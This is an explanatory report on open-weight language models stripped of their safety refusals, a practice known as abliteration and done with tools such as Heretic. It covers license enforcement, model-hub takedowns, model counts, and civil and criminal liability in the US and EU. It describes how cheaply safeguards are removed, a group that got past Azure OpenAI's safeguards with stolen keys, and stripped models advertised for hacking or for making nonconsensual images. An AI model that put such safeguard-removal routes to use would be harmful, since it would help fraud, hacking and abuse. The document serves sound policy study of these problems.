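File size explains much of that difficulty. Each release of Heretic is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, so a volunteer can easily store a copy. A large model can exceed a hundred gigabytes, and someone has to pay to store and distribute it. A developer that wants to limit stripped models may therefore achieve more by acting against the models than against the tool, even though each deleted model is easy to replace.

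One supporter warned that if GitHub removed the main repository, every fork on the site would disappear with it. The concern was plausible because GitHub disabled an entire network of forks in response to the LLaMA notice, after Meta's contractor said that most or all of them infringed. Copies on Codeberg and IPFS would survive such a removal.

The original Heretic project was archived on GitHub on 28 November 2026, which normally leaves the code available to download but prevents further changes. Nothing links this to Meta's notice, which had arrived six months earlier. As of May, according to the plan, only Weidmann could approve changes to the main repository. Heretic's open-source license lets others continue the work in their own copies, though it is unclear whether any copy has become an established successor. Without one, the tool may gradually stop working on new models as their designs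 change, but the existing version would still work on the models it already supports, including older versions of Llama.

### Enforcement on hosted services

A company that runs a model on its own computers can enforce its rules by closing accounts. It doesn't need to own a copyright in the weights or win a lawsuit, because it is only refusing service. Henderson and Lemley write that this enforcement reduces users' privacy, since the company has to examine potentially confidential material to find violations.

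Account suspension can work even against people who remove safeguards from a closed model. OpenAI and some other companies let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who used less than a dollar of this fine-tuning to produce a version of ChatGPT without safety guardrails. Fine-tuning can be just as cheap on an open-weight model, but the altered ChatGPT stayed on OpenAI's computers, where the company could inspect the training examples, watch how the customer used the model and delete it.

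A banned customer can open another account or switch to an open-weight model, so suspension alone may only delay them. Microsoft went further in December 2024 and sued a group that it later named Storm-2139. By Microsoft's account, the group stole access keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for other businesses. A key works like a password and identifies which customer to charge. The group built and sold access to software that let people use the stolen keys and get around the service's safeguards. Users made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

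Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to make content that its rules prohibited. It cancelled the group's access and strengthened its defenses, then sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, which helped the company's investigators gather evidence. Members of the group began guessing online about who had been identified, and some blamed one another. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

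The lawsuit is consistent with Henderson and Lemley's finding about license terms. Microsoft relied on laws against computer hacking and organized crime, among others. The defendants had allegedly broken into a service with stolen keys, whereas someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy of Llama does not break into a service. The defendants also left records on Microsoft's servers each time they used the service.

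The same difference exists among Meta's own products. Meta has offered Llama both as a download and as a hosted service, where customers send requests to a model running on Meta's computers. Meta changed the terms of the hosted service on 21 May 2026, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes. The new terms allow Meta to keep a customer's content when its systems flag a possible policy violation, and to use that content as evidence if it wants to suspend the customer.

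Meta can end the license for a downloaded model after any breach, and the user must then delete the model and everything derived from it. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* warns that this could seriously disrupt a business that has built Llama into its products. It also notes that the license does not say whether users get time to correct a breach first. An established company would probably comply, but Meta cannot check whether a private user has deleted the files.

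### Why breaches are hard to detect

A developer cannot enforce its terms against someone it does not know about, and it cannot see people remove a model's safeguards on their own computers. Meta may know that they downloaded Llama if they used its official page, but millions of people have done so, and the download does not reveal which of them went on to remove the safeguards. Someone who gets the model from another user may not appear in Meta's records at all.

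Even a large penalty deters few people when detection is this unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a user would pay $50,000 in damages and legal fees if a breach were discovered, and that the developer discovers one in every 100,000 private breaches. A breach then costs the user an average of 50 cents. Raising the penalty to $500,000 would raise that average to only $5.

A breach usually comes to light when somebody publishes the modified model. Uploaders often put "abliterated" or "heretic" in a model's name so that people can find it. A developer can also compare the uploaded weights with its own to identify the original model, since abliteration leaves most weights nearly unchanged. The comparison can't identify who made the copy if the uploader used a false name. Police may also find a model stripped of its safeguards on a suspect's computer while investigating something more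 serious than a license breach.

Outsiders sometimes find breaches before the developer does. The AI safety company Alice tested models stripped of their safeguards with the Financial Times, and had not notified Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings with the newspaper. The Financial Times then reported that it had stripped Llama 3.3 itself. If the terms for that model contain the same ban as those for Llama 3.2, the newspaper was publicly reporting its own breach. Meta is not known to have taken action against the newspaper, and would have had little reason to sue journalists for reporting a safety problem.

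License enforcement therefore falls mainly on people who work in the open, such as hobbyists who share their models and researchers who publish their methods. A fraudster who strips a model's safeguards and tells nobody faces almost no risk from the license. Most users download a stripped model that somebody else has made, so this would matter less if developers could reliably stop people from publishing such models. Meta's notice to Heretic targeted that kind of supplier, and developers can find suppliers by searching a model hub. But they have to keep searching, because any user with a saved copy can upload it again under another name.

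## What happens when a model hub takes a stripped model down?

When Hugging Face takes down a stripped model, people can no longer download it from that page, and programs that fetch it from there stop working. Copies people have already saved still work. A takedown therefore keeps the model only from new users who don't find it somewhere else.

A hub is better placed than a developer to act against stripped models. It can inspect every public file on its site, see which account uploaded it, and delete it without going to court or proving that it owns a copyright. But Hugging Face has left thousands of stripped models online, partly because its rules don't clearly forbid them.

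### What the hub's rules cover

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. But as Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards isn't necessarily designing it for those purposes.

Hugging Face could cite another sentence in its policy against most stripped language models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy from 22 August 2026, requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to minimize the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Someone who removes a model's refusals and then uploads it has done roughly the opposite. However, the number of stripped models still online suggests that Hugging Face doesn't read the duty so strictly.

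Users can report a model they think breaks the rules. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, an older post about moderation, the company asks the model's owner to make a reasonable effort to address such reports. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers several responses:

- showing the model less prominently in trending lists and feeds
- asking the owner to make it private
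- gating it, so that people must request access or accept conditions before they can download it
- disabling access to it

Only the last of these is a takedown. Gating gives the hub a record of who downloaded the model, but any of them can upload an ungated copy.

Hugging Face promises "immediate action" on clear violations of its policy, according to ConductAtlas. It can also suspend the uploader's account, which blocks their access to everything stored there. The uploader can contest the decision by email.

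American law sets a separate procedure for copyright complaints. A developer that claims to own a model's weights can send Hugging Face a notice, and the hub will usually disable the model. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice, and the hub then restores the model after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. No developer is known to have sued over a stripped model, so an uploader who contests a notice has a fair chance of getting the model back. But the uploader must give their real name and address in the counter-notice and accept the authority of a court, which many anonymous uploaders would rather avoid.

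### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting companies generally since 17 February 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024), a law firm's client alert, explains that hosts must let people report illegal content and that users can challenge a platform's decision to restrict their posts. Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services*, which reproduces the Act's text, lists the reporting system among the duties of every hosting service, whatever its size. Once a host receives a report detailed enough to show that content is illegal, it can no longer claim not to know, and it may lose its protection from liability if it leaves the content online.

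These duties concern illegal content. A language model does not appear to be illegal in the EU merely because it no longer refuses requests, so if someone reports a model only for that reason, Hugging Face is free to decide whether to take it down. Reports about apps that undress people in photographs are easier to support because an EU ban on such apps took effect in December 2026.

### How many stripped models are there?

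Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to NPR. Much of the recent growth came from Heretic. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, estimates that people published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

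Other counts differ because researchers searched in different ways. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a small set of known examples and traced links between models, such as one being a compressed copy of another. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated".

| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
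| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Over 11,000 | Models found through their links to other models and data |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories of text-generating models that matched keywords |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Repositories that an AI model classified as stripped |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models |
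| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

A repository is a model's page and storage space, and several repositories can hold versions of the same model. Some counts may also be too high. For example, Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which probably brought in models made for interactive fiction.

Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behave as labeled by giving 50 harmful requests, mostly simple questions without jailbreak tricks, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 classified the responses. In a sample of 300, its judgment of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of cases. On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the modified models with 80.0%.

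This compares 20 modified models with five unmodified ones, rather than testing each model before and after modification. One of the unmodified models was also unusually permissive, complying with 39% of the requests. The gap is still too large for these details to explain, so a label such as "uncensored" is usually a good guide to how a model behaves, which helps hubs find stripped models as much as it helps people who want one.

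### One model removed, similar ones left online

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had openly marketed for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker reported the removal in November, the same uploader still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The same account also offered an "unrestricted" version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

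Hugging Face may have acted because of how the uploader advertised the model. Its policy depends on what a model is designed for, and moderators can learn little about that from the weights, so they have to rely largely on the description. If so, an uploader can avoid removal by deleting a few words from the description without changing the model.

The description can't fully explain the removal, though, because Stokel-Walker found other models on the site whose uploaders also marketed them for offensive hacking. The creators of one said they had tested it by having it write ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others. Perhaps the removed model was the only one anybody had reported.

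The company's earlier removals were uneven too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how the company took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder removed one of the Xi models, saying its "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the content policy forbids. An uploader who looks around the site would reasonably conclude that removal is unlikely.

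### Can a hub find the models it wants to remove?

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and Casper and colleagues write that such platforms can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies. Testing how a model behaves requires running it, which is expensive for thousands of models with different designs.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, published in July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin audited *Spaces*, a part of the site that Hugging Face can observe much more easily. Spaces are apps that let visitors run a model in their browser without downloading it. The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had an AI model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking what they produced, and none checked what users asked for.

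The researchers, from the group AI Forensics, then prompted nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces to make a clothed person topless, and seven generated the image. The test used an AI-generated picture so that no real person was involved.

The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces to learn what visitors wanted. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualizing the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Visitors who got an error may also have rephrased the same request and tried again, which would inflate the number of requests but not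 necessarily the share that were sexual.

The audit did not cover stripped language models, and many of the image models may never have had safeguards to remove. The audit is still relevant because Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without consent much more clearly than it bans stripped models. The company had a clear rule and could easily see the apps, yet the apps had almost no safeguards. This makes it harder to blame weak enforcement entirely on the difficulty of finding violations.

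Automated checks could help. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether an app can make such images, and said it had used the prototype to find several such apps on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the European Commission was by then examining the audit's findings.

A November search for malware showed that one person can check the entire hub for some kinds of violation. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five with a hidden program that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. The person behind two of them had labeled them "uncensored", apparently as bait. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled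 them, and one copy was still available from the online library of Ollama, a program for running models at home.

Malware leaves a recognizable pattern in a file, and nobody disputes that hubs should remove it. Hugging Face could search just as easily for stripped models whose names identify them as stripped. But a scan can't determine which of them break its rules, so the company would have to decide that itself.

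### Where removed models go

The best-documented migration between hubs involved image models. In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing such models, announced that it would ban models of real people after pressure from payment processors. It gave the original uploaders a short period before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

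Civitai's warning gave people time to make copies, so a ban may lose much of its effect if the hub announces it in advance. Image models also tend to be far smaller than language models, so a group of volunteers would find it much harder to archive 5,000 large language models.

The 5,000 re-uploads show that models remained available after the ban, but not how many people kept using them. Some of Civitai's visitors may never have learned where the models had moved. To measure the effect on use, researchers would need download figures for the same models on both sites, before and after the ban.

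The uploader, or anyone else with a copy, can also put a removed model back on the same hub under a new account and a different name. The hub can recognize an identical file from its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, but changing the file changes the fingerprint. Including "abliterated" in the new name helps people who want the model find it, but also lets moderators find it by searching for that word.

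Many copies of a stripped model already exist before a hub takes it down. After somebody strips a model, other people often compress it by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each stripped original on Hugging Face. One publisher's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 compressed copies, or about nine each, while other publishers' originals averaged just under two. The models that people most want to copy are therefore likely to be the hardest to remove.

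10a Labs concludes that removing an original stripped model does little to reduce its availability. Its best example is an account that had published 936 compressed copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. 10a Labs writes that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many of the 936 are still available, which weakens the example.

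Some users would not notice a removal from Hugging Face. 10a Labs examined 1,643 GitHub projects that use or recommend stripped models, and classified a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the projects mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Another platform, mentioned in 110 projects, was the messaging app Telegram, where people can ask a bot questions without ever downloading a model.

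Other hubs are not always more permissive. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, where people have already uploaded some of Heretic's models. That may be why, after Meta's notice, the Heretic project looked for storage that does not depend on any one company.

Anyone who saved a copy of a stripped model can upload it again after a takedown, however hard it was to strip. If nobody saved a copy, somebody has to strip the original again, which took minutes for Llama 3.3 but thousands of dollars' worth of computing for GLM-5.3. A takedown is therefore more effective if it happens before many people have downloaded the model, especially when the safeguards are expensive to remove.

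### Would it help to remove the largest publishers?

A few accounts supply most of the stripped models that people download. Of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data, the five largest had 60.6% of all recorded downloads and the 20 largest had 85.8%. 10a Labs found a similar pattern among compressed copies, 52% of which came from three accounts. The stripping itself is much less concentrated, and 61% of the people who do it published only one stripped model.

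10a Labs therefore describes the accounts that make compressed copies as the narrowest point in the supply. Hugging Face could review 20 accounts far more easily than 1,303. The owners of large accounts also have more to lose. Some have spent years building an audience and a system for taking requests, and would have to start again under a new name if Hugging Face banned them.

But removing an account would cut downloads by less than the account's share, because some users would find the same models elsewhere. If Hugging Face removed the five largest accounts and half of their users did so, downloads would fall by about 30%, not 61%. The real proportion could be higher or lower than half, but replacements would probably appear fairly quickly. The largest accounts do much of the compression automatically, with methods that others can copy. Also, one of the most popular publishers in Sokhansanj's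 data had become less active by 2025, yet the number of stripped models kept growing. However, that publisher slowed down without any known takedown, so others had no reason to fear being removed next, as they might after a takedown.

The two studies' findings also conflict on how much compressed copies matter. In Sokhansanj's data, repositories labeled as compressed had only 10.1% of downloads. Yet the most downloaded account, with 21.5% of the total, is the one 10a Labs lists as the largest publisher of compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels, which are often missing or wrong, and this may explain the conflict. Until somebody resolves it, Hugging Face would do better to choose accounts by their downloads than by how many copies they publish.

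Removing whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. One of the three largest publishers of compressed copies had more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them were stripped. Hugging Face could delete only the stripped models, which would hurt fewer people but give the publisher less reason to stop publishing them.

### A possible new owner

NVIDIA, which publishes its own open-weight models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the sale still needed regulatory approval and that the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027.

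NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models "from every model builder" and said NVIDIA could help improve safety there. The announcement does not mention stripped models.

According to Huang, NVIDIA already contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else. Some of its models may still carry the October 2025 license, which restricts the removal of guardrails. At present, NVIDIA would have to ask Hugging Face to take down a stripped copy of such a model. As Hugging Face's owner, it could change the hub's policy and remove the copy itself, without showing that it holds a copyright in the weights. But NVIDIA has dropped the guardrail clause from its newer licenses, so it may have little interest in removing such copies.

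## Who is legally liable when a stripped model causes harm?

Someone who uses a stripped model to commit fraud or make illegal images is liable under ordinary criminal law, and prosecutors have brought cases against people who misused open-weight image generators. The law is much less certain about the person who removed the safeguards, the person who published the stripped copy and the company that developed the original model. No known court ruling has held any of them liable for harm done with a stripped language model.

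### The person who does the harm

Laws against fraud, hacking and harassment apply whatever tool the offender uses. A prosecutor has to prove the act and usually the intent, but not that anyone removed a model's safeguards.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in 2024 with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home since 1969. That protection does not cover abuse images of real children. The judge let the production and distribution charges stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

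American authorities have also moved against websites that publish deepfake nudes. *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (TechSpot, 2026) describes a federal operation. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that Manhattan prosecutors acted in September against sites showing the likenesses of 1,200 people. Investigators can close a site without knowing which model produced the images, but the closure does not affect the model.

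A victim can sue the offender for damages, but an anonymous fraudster is hard to find and may have no money. Victims therefore have a reason to look for another defendant.

Companies are easier to sue. *Unlocking the Weights*, a client alert from the law firm Cooley, warns that a business running an open-weight model takes on responsibility for safeguards against inappropriate content. The business may also lack a supplier's promise to cover claims over harmful outputs. A business that deployed a stripped model and harmed a customer would probably have to pay the whole claim itself.

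### The person who removed the safeguards

American law has no general ban on removing a model's safeguards. If someone else uses the stripped model to cause harm, the victim could sue whoever removed the safeguards for negligence or for aiding the wrongdoer.

Aiding requires more than knowing that some users will do harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State used their services. The claimants needed to show that the companies had consciously taken part in the wrongdoing. In 2025, the court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided drug cartels by supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. A hobbyist who strips a model and offers it to everyone has a similar defense, but someone who strips a model for a customer who has said they plan to write ransomware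 does not.

To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the remover owed a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused the harm. Courts often treat a criminal's later decision as breaking the link between the carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. A remover who advertised a model as "uncensored" would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. But the victim would still have to prove that the criminal used that model and would have failed without it.

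Britain has proposed a more direct rule for AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone had used the tool, so the offense could apply to someone who altered a model at home and never shared it.

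The offense depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. An image generator fine-tuned on abuse images would clearly qualify, but an abliterated language model would not qualify merely because it no longer refuses requests. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the start of 2026. Prosecutors cannot use the offense until Parliament passes the bill and ministers bring the offense into force.

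### When a modifier counts as a manufacturer

European product law can hold people liable for harm even if they were careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers software, including AI systems. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

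The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write them into national law by that date. (The directive's article on scope reads "after 9 December", but under its other provisions the old rules cover only products supplied before that date.) No court has yet been able to apply the new rules.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety law does not already define a substantial modification for that kind of product, the change must meet two conditions:

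- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. It is less clear that the developer failed to foresee the change, since Google has called abliteration a known challenge for all open models. Read literally, the condition that the change be unforeseen could let someone who removes refusals avoid manufacturer status because the developer had carefully assessed that risk. The directive's preamble describes substantial modification without mentioning foresight, so a court might try to avoid that result.

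The directive will not cover most hobbyists. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial. Someone who strips a model and posts it on Hugging Face for free is therefore probably exempt. The startup Abliteration probably is not, because it sells access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3. The modification could also make its product count as new, even though Z.ai released the original before the rules applied.

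The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. They cannot claim under it for purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, and companies cannot claim at all. Most victims of scams and of hacking attacks on companies would have to rely on other laws.

### How far safety removal falls below the EU's compute threshold

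The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Regulators enforce these duties with fines, so the Act does not itself compensate victims. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act leaves open who is responsible after somebody modifies a model.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

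For many language models, the amount of training computation is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used in training. One of the Commission's example models has 1.54 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A modifier would have to train it on more than 6 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

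Suppose somebody fine-tunes this model to comply with harmful requests, making three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, for a total of 15 million tokens. A simple form of abliteration might use 100,000 tokens, running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each through the model to find what produces its refusals.

| Activity | Tokens processed | Operations | Size relative to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
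| Original training | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3 times the threshold |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 6 trillion | 5.5 × 10²² | |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | 15 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 400,000 times smaller |
| Simple abliteration | 100,000 | At most 9 × 10¹⁴ | 60 million times smaller |

Removing safeguards from a large model also falls far below the threshold. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to abliterate GLM-5.3. If each chip cost $2 an hour, that paid for 2,200 chip-hours, or roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations at the chip speed and utilization in another of the Commission's examples. If modifiers don't know the original training computation and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies under the guidelines instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, some 850 times the estimate for Anthropic.

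The compute test is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* ties provider status to the one-third threshold and describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

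The original developer therefore keeps most of the responsibility. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if they publish the weights under an open-source license. The European Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that a developer should consider smaller ones, such as abliteration. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to meet these duties, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

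### The publisher of a stripped copy

The publisher of a stripped model may be someone other than the person who removed its safeguards, such as someone who compresses and uploads stripped models or a business that runs one for paying customers. *People v. Sol Ecom*, San Francisco's lawsuit over nudification websites, shows what authorities can do when the publisher runs a service. The websites generate fake nude images from photographs of clothed people.

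San Francisco sued in August 2024 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public lawyers act against businesses that break other laws. The City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the operators of violating state and federal laws on intimate images and, in some cases, child abuse images. It also accuses them of aiding users who broke those laws.

The city quoted the operators' advertising, which included offers to "see anyone naked", as evidence that they knew what they were doing. It alleged that they did not check for consent and that several had failed to use available technology to detect images of children. The city asked for $2,500 per violation and an order requiring web hosts, payment processors and other companies to stop supporting the sites.

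One defendant, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By February 2026, another defendant had settled, and the city expected default judgments (issued when a defendant does not respond) against at least three more. City Attorney David Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that 11 sites had shut down, at least in California. The city was still trying to deliver the lawsuit to one defendant.

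The suit has made some large sites harder to reach, but it has done less to establish the law, because settlements and default judgments leave a defendant's best arguments untested. These include the free speech challenges that lawyers predicted in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Briver's $100,000 payment was also small. At $2,500 per violation, it would cover 40 violations, while the sites in the case together received hundreds of millions of visits in a year.

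Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that San Francisco could use a default judgment to obtain orders against the companies that keep a site running, even if the site's owner never came to court. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that the city has since also demanded the removal of eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's.

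The city described how people had fine-tuned open-source image generators to make pornography, but it sued only website operators. Someone who only uploads a model would be harder to sue on the same theory, because they do not receive users' photographs or deliver the images. The uploader's description of the model could provide some of the missing evidence, especially if the uploader advertised it for an illegal purpose.

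The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Act's fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

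A nudification app is clearly an AI system, but a file of weights may not be one until somebody adds the software needed to use it, so an uploader could argue that the ban does not apply. The ban also does not cover a language model that explains how to make a weapon. Hubs that host either kind of model have separate duties to respond to reports of illegal content.

### The original developer

No court appears to have held a developer liable because someone removed an open-weight model's safeguards. But American courts have decided cases involving manufacturers whose customers removed safety guards from machines.

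In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics molding machine, and a young worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the machine's design, because a manufacturer need not make safety features that nobody can get around. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn about using it without its guard.

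*Robinson* would help an AI developer more than *Liriano* would help a victim. A warning might have prevented the meat grinder operator's injury, but warning a fraudster that a model has lost its safeguards does not protect the person he defrauds. But rules vary between states, and some courts give more weight to whether the manufacturer could foresee the alteration. A victim could also argue that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its safeguards in ten minutes.

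Developers already face lawsuits over models they run themselves. Women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of them that its Grok model generated, and a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI controls the service that made the images, whereas the developer of a stripped model could blame the person who altered it.

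The European Union directive gives developers a similar defense. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. But if a court decided that weak safeguards were the defect, the developer would be no less liable because a criminal had exploited them. A license also could not limit what the developer owed to an injured person.

The defense is also weaker if the change was within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes the manufacturer authorized. A claimant could argue that a developer who released a model under the permissive MIT license had authorized the removal of safeguards. A court might answer that general permission to modify a model is not approval of every change. A clause banning safety removal would help the developer argue that it had not authorized the change, even if nobody could enforce the clause against users.

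The same clause could make the developer ineligible for the directive's open-source exemption, because the exemption describes licenses that leave everyone free to change the software. Even without the clause, the exemption may not help large companies much, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial, for instance if a company releases a model to attract customers to its paid services.

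### California's vetoed bill and proposals in Congress

In 2024, California's legislature tried to settle developers' responsibility for modified copies of their models. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

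The duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies altered without fine-tuning and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who used more operations than that to fine-tune a copy, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. The bill's limit was 30% of the minimum computing for a covered model, close to the one-third that the European Commission later chose. An abliterated copy would have been a derivative, so the original developer would have had to consider it when deciding how to test and protect the model.

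SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones could also be dangerous. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not include SB 1047's duty to prevent harm from derivatives.

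Congress does not appear to have passed any law aimed specifically at stripped models, and no prominent bill is known to have that aim. The closest proposal is probably the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 and which does not appear to have become law. The bill would treat AI systems as products, let victims sue developers over defective designs, and make businesses that substantially modify a system liable as developers.

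### Should developers pay for harm done with stripped models?

The main argument for developer liability is that developers choose what a model learns and how firmly its safeguards are built in, and those choices affect every later copy. Developers are also easier to find and more able to pay damages than many of the people who remove safeguards or use stripped models to commit crimes. If developers had to pay for some of the harm, they would have a reason to spend more on safeguards or to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

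Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planned release would lead to $10 million in harm, and that better safeguards would cost $2 million and reduce the harm to $6 million. A developer that pays for all the harm would save $4 million by spending $2 million, so it improves the safeguards. If better safeguards would reduce the harm only to $9 million, the developer would spend $2 million to save $1 million, so it does not buy them. In that case, liability compensates victims but does not make the model harder to strip.

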